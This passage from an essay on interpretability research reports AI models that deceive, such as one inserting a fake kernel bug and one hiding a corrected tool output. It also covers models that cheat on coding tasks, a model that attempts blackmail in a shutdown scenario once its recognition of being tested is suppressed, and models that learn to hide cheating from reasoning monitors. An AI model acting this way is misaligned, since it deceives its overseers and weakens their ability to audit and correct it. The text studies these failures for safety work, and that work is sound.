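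The state of a model before fine-tuning also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, projected the activations for each test prompt onto 150 random directions and used them to predict how well aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. The predictions explained between 22 and 52 percent of the variance. They also found that fine-tuning changed the activations for training and test prompts in more similar ways when the two sets had occupied overlapping subspaces beforehand. These results fit a geometric explanation, but they don't require features, personas or a shortage of dimensions. A direct test would compare models that store the same features in different numbers of dimensions. If crowding is the cause, the effect should shrink as the number of dimensions grows.

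### Directions tied to words

Another method begins with the model's output. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" makes it available to many processes in the brain. The researchers looked for representations with a similar function in language models, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

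Their tool, the Jacobian lens, assigns a direction to every token in the model's vocabulary. For a given layer, they calculated how a small change to the activation vector h would alter the final layer's vector h_final, at the same position in the text and at all later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying J by the model's output matrix gives one direction per token. If an activation vector has a large dot product with the direction for "fraud", it would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to produce that word now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to mention fraud from the concept's use in a particular prompt.

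About 25 of these directions were active at a time in the middle layers. Together they never explained more than 10 percent of the variance of the activations, but their influence on the model's reports was much larger. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", it named rugby. Such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 88 percent of trials. As described earlier, the same study found that a component with 6 to 7 percent of the variance of a concept's vector had far more effect than the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from altering the word directions in later layers, even its small effect disappeared.

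Some of this follows from the definition, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on words. More surprisingly, they report that the same directions matter for reasoning that the model doesn't put into words, and that a model without these directions still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. The result is worrying for AI safety because a dictionary could explain 93 percent of the variance of a concept's vector and still miss the component that the model's report depends on.

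Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, compares these representations to the small part of mental activity that a person can describe and control. This comparison is also the basis for using the lens in audits, since deliberate planning should leave traces in these representations.

### Audits with the lens

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model with the planted interest in reward models, at the start of its answers to ordinary requests such as a recipe for banana bread or the product of 17 and 23. "Reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's 25 highest-ranked tokens, but never did in a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older method, which applies the output matrix directly to the middle layers, found neither word.

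This is a clear difference, but the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know would have seen them among "assistant", "chat", "bot" and other words you would expect when a language model describes itself. Comparing the model with the clean one would have made them stand out, but a model whose flaw arose early in training may have no clean version.

They also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, at four stages of its training. When asked for an ordinary function to check credit-card numbers, the model at the later stages had "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" near the top of the list, while the version without the harmful training did not. However, these words were already prominent when the model had been trained only on synthetic documents about cheating, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. At that stage they may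 have reflected knowledge of deception rather than an intention to deceive. Templeton and colleagues had warned against confusing knowledge of lies with lying, and the lens alone can't distinguish them.

Anthropic has also used internal representations to assess its commercial models. Gurnee and colleagues describe cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel and decided to insert a false one. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model's text contained any word related to deception. In another, the model corrected a tool's wrong output without disclosing it, and the lens showed "hiding" even before that output had arrived. Gurnee and colleagues traced this to the instructions, which described the tool calls as private, but someone who saw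 only the word could easily have taken it as a sign that the model was planning to hide something.

Such cases suggest explanations for behaviour that an auditor has already found suspicious. They don't show how often the same words appear when a model does nothing wrong, so they can't give an error rate for a detector.

Anthropic used internal directions to study preferences in one of its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. Researchers had derived directions for 171 emotions from stories about them, and measured how active these directions were while models considered tasks they tended to choose. Activity correlated with an emotion's intensity (0.35 to 0.43), but not consistently with its pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). The card concluded that the directions tracked heightened engagement rather than positive feeling. The emotion labels alone would have suggested a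 different conclusion, and the method would have missed any preference unrelated to the 171 chosen emotions.

### What the laboratories expect

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared its eventual use to a medical scan that could reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Part of his argument is that testing a model's behavior could miss such problems, since a sufficiently capable model could behave well whenever people test it.

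Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied to hopes of this kind the next month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that dictionaries miss concepts and reconstruct activations with errors, so finding no deception doesn't rule it out. He didn't expect behavioural tests to be highly reliable either. He recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of defence, for instance to investigate why a model has done something odd.

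Much of the disagreement concerns the word "reliably". Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 99 percent of deceptive answers but also flags 1 percent of honest ones. In a million answers, it would raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Such a detector could be accurate enough to choose answers for closer study but not nearly accurate enough to certify a model.

How much a second check adds depends on whether both checks miss the same models. If behavioural tests miss 10 percent of deceptive models and an internal detector misses 30 percent, using both would miss 3 percent if their failures were independent. If the detector failed on every model that passed the behavioural tests, using both would still miss 10 percent. The benchmarks give some reason to worry about this overlap, because internal methods have often succeeded on models that prompting could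 also expose.

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up the complete reverse-engineering of networks as their main aim. Instead, they chose problems on which they could measure progress and tried the simplest method first. One of their examples was an Anthropic study in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of being tested and observed how its behaviour changed. Such a study needs a direction that works, but not a full dictionary or a theory of features.

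In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubted that anyone could reduce such complex systems to mechanisms people can follow, and preferred to study representations from the top down. Leo Gao replied to the pragmatic turn in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He defended the attempt to understand networks fully and pointed to progress with models trained to have few connections.

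A probe for deception learns from known examples and may fail when a more capable system deceives in some new way. An account of the mechanism might still apply, which is an advantage of Gao's position that short-term comparisons can't measure. But the account has this advantage only if it is nearly complete, and the circuit graphs and dictionaries of recent years are not. Nanda's case is stronger for decisions about current models, while the 2022 hope remains a reason for basic research.

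### When the system can recognise a test

More capable models are more likely to recognise when a situation is artificial. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which an assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 71 percent of 180 runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail.

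The researchers then removed 28 word directions connected with tests and fiction. Mentions of a test fell to 3 percent of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. In most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, though not the only one. The original runs had not revealed this, so the result is one of the best arguments for reading activations. It doesn't show that the model had a standing goal of self-preservation, since its behaviour varied from run to run even without the sense of being tested.

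The same method could become less useful with later systems. The lens has a direction for each token, so it works best for concepts that a single token can name, and a system with unfamiliar concepts may plan using ones that have no name. The lens's output is also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model may carry out well-practised behaviour without involving these representations. A deceptive habit that training had rewarded thousands of times might be harder to see than a deception that the model had to work out.

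Training can also change what the instruments show. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, and it learned to cheat without writing about it. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked for its reflections, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. The lens then showed words such as "honest" and "integrity", and removing the directions for those words reversed most of the improvement, so the directions had contributed to it. But if developers routinely train models in this way, an auditor will need to run such a removal test before treating "honest" as a good sign.

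The toy models suggest that sparsity creates a further difficulty. A plan to deceive might depend on features that are active only in rare circumstances, such as a chance to copy the model's weights unnoticed. Rare features are the most likely to share dimensions, and in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments with unequal frequencies, most SAE designs recovered almost only the common ones. A feature active on one token in a billion would appear about eight times in the 8 billion activation vectors used to train an SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its contribution would probably end up in the unexplained residual.

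Researchers can make such a feature more common by staging the circumstances many times, as they did with the executive's emails. But if a model detects the staging, its activations may differ from those it would have if the opportunity were real.
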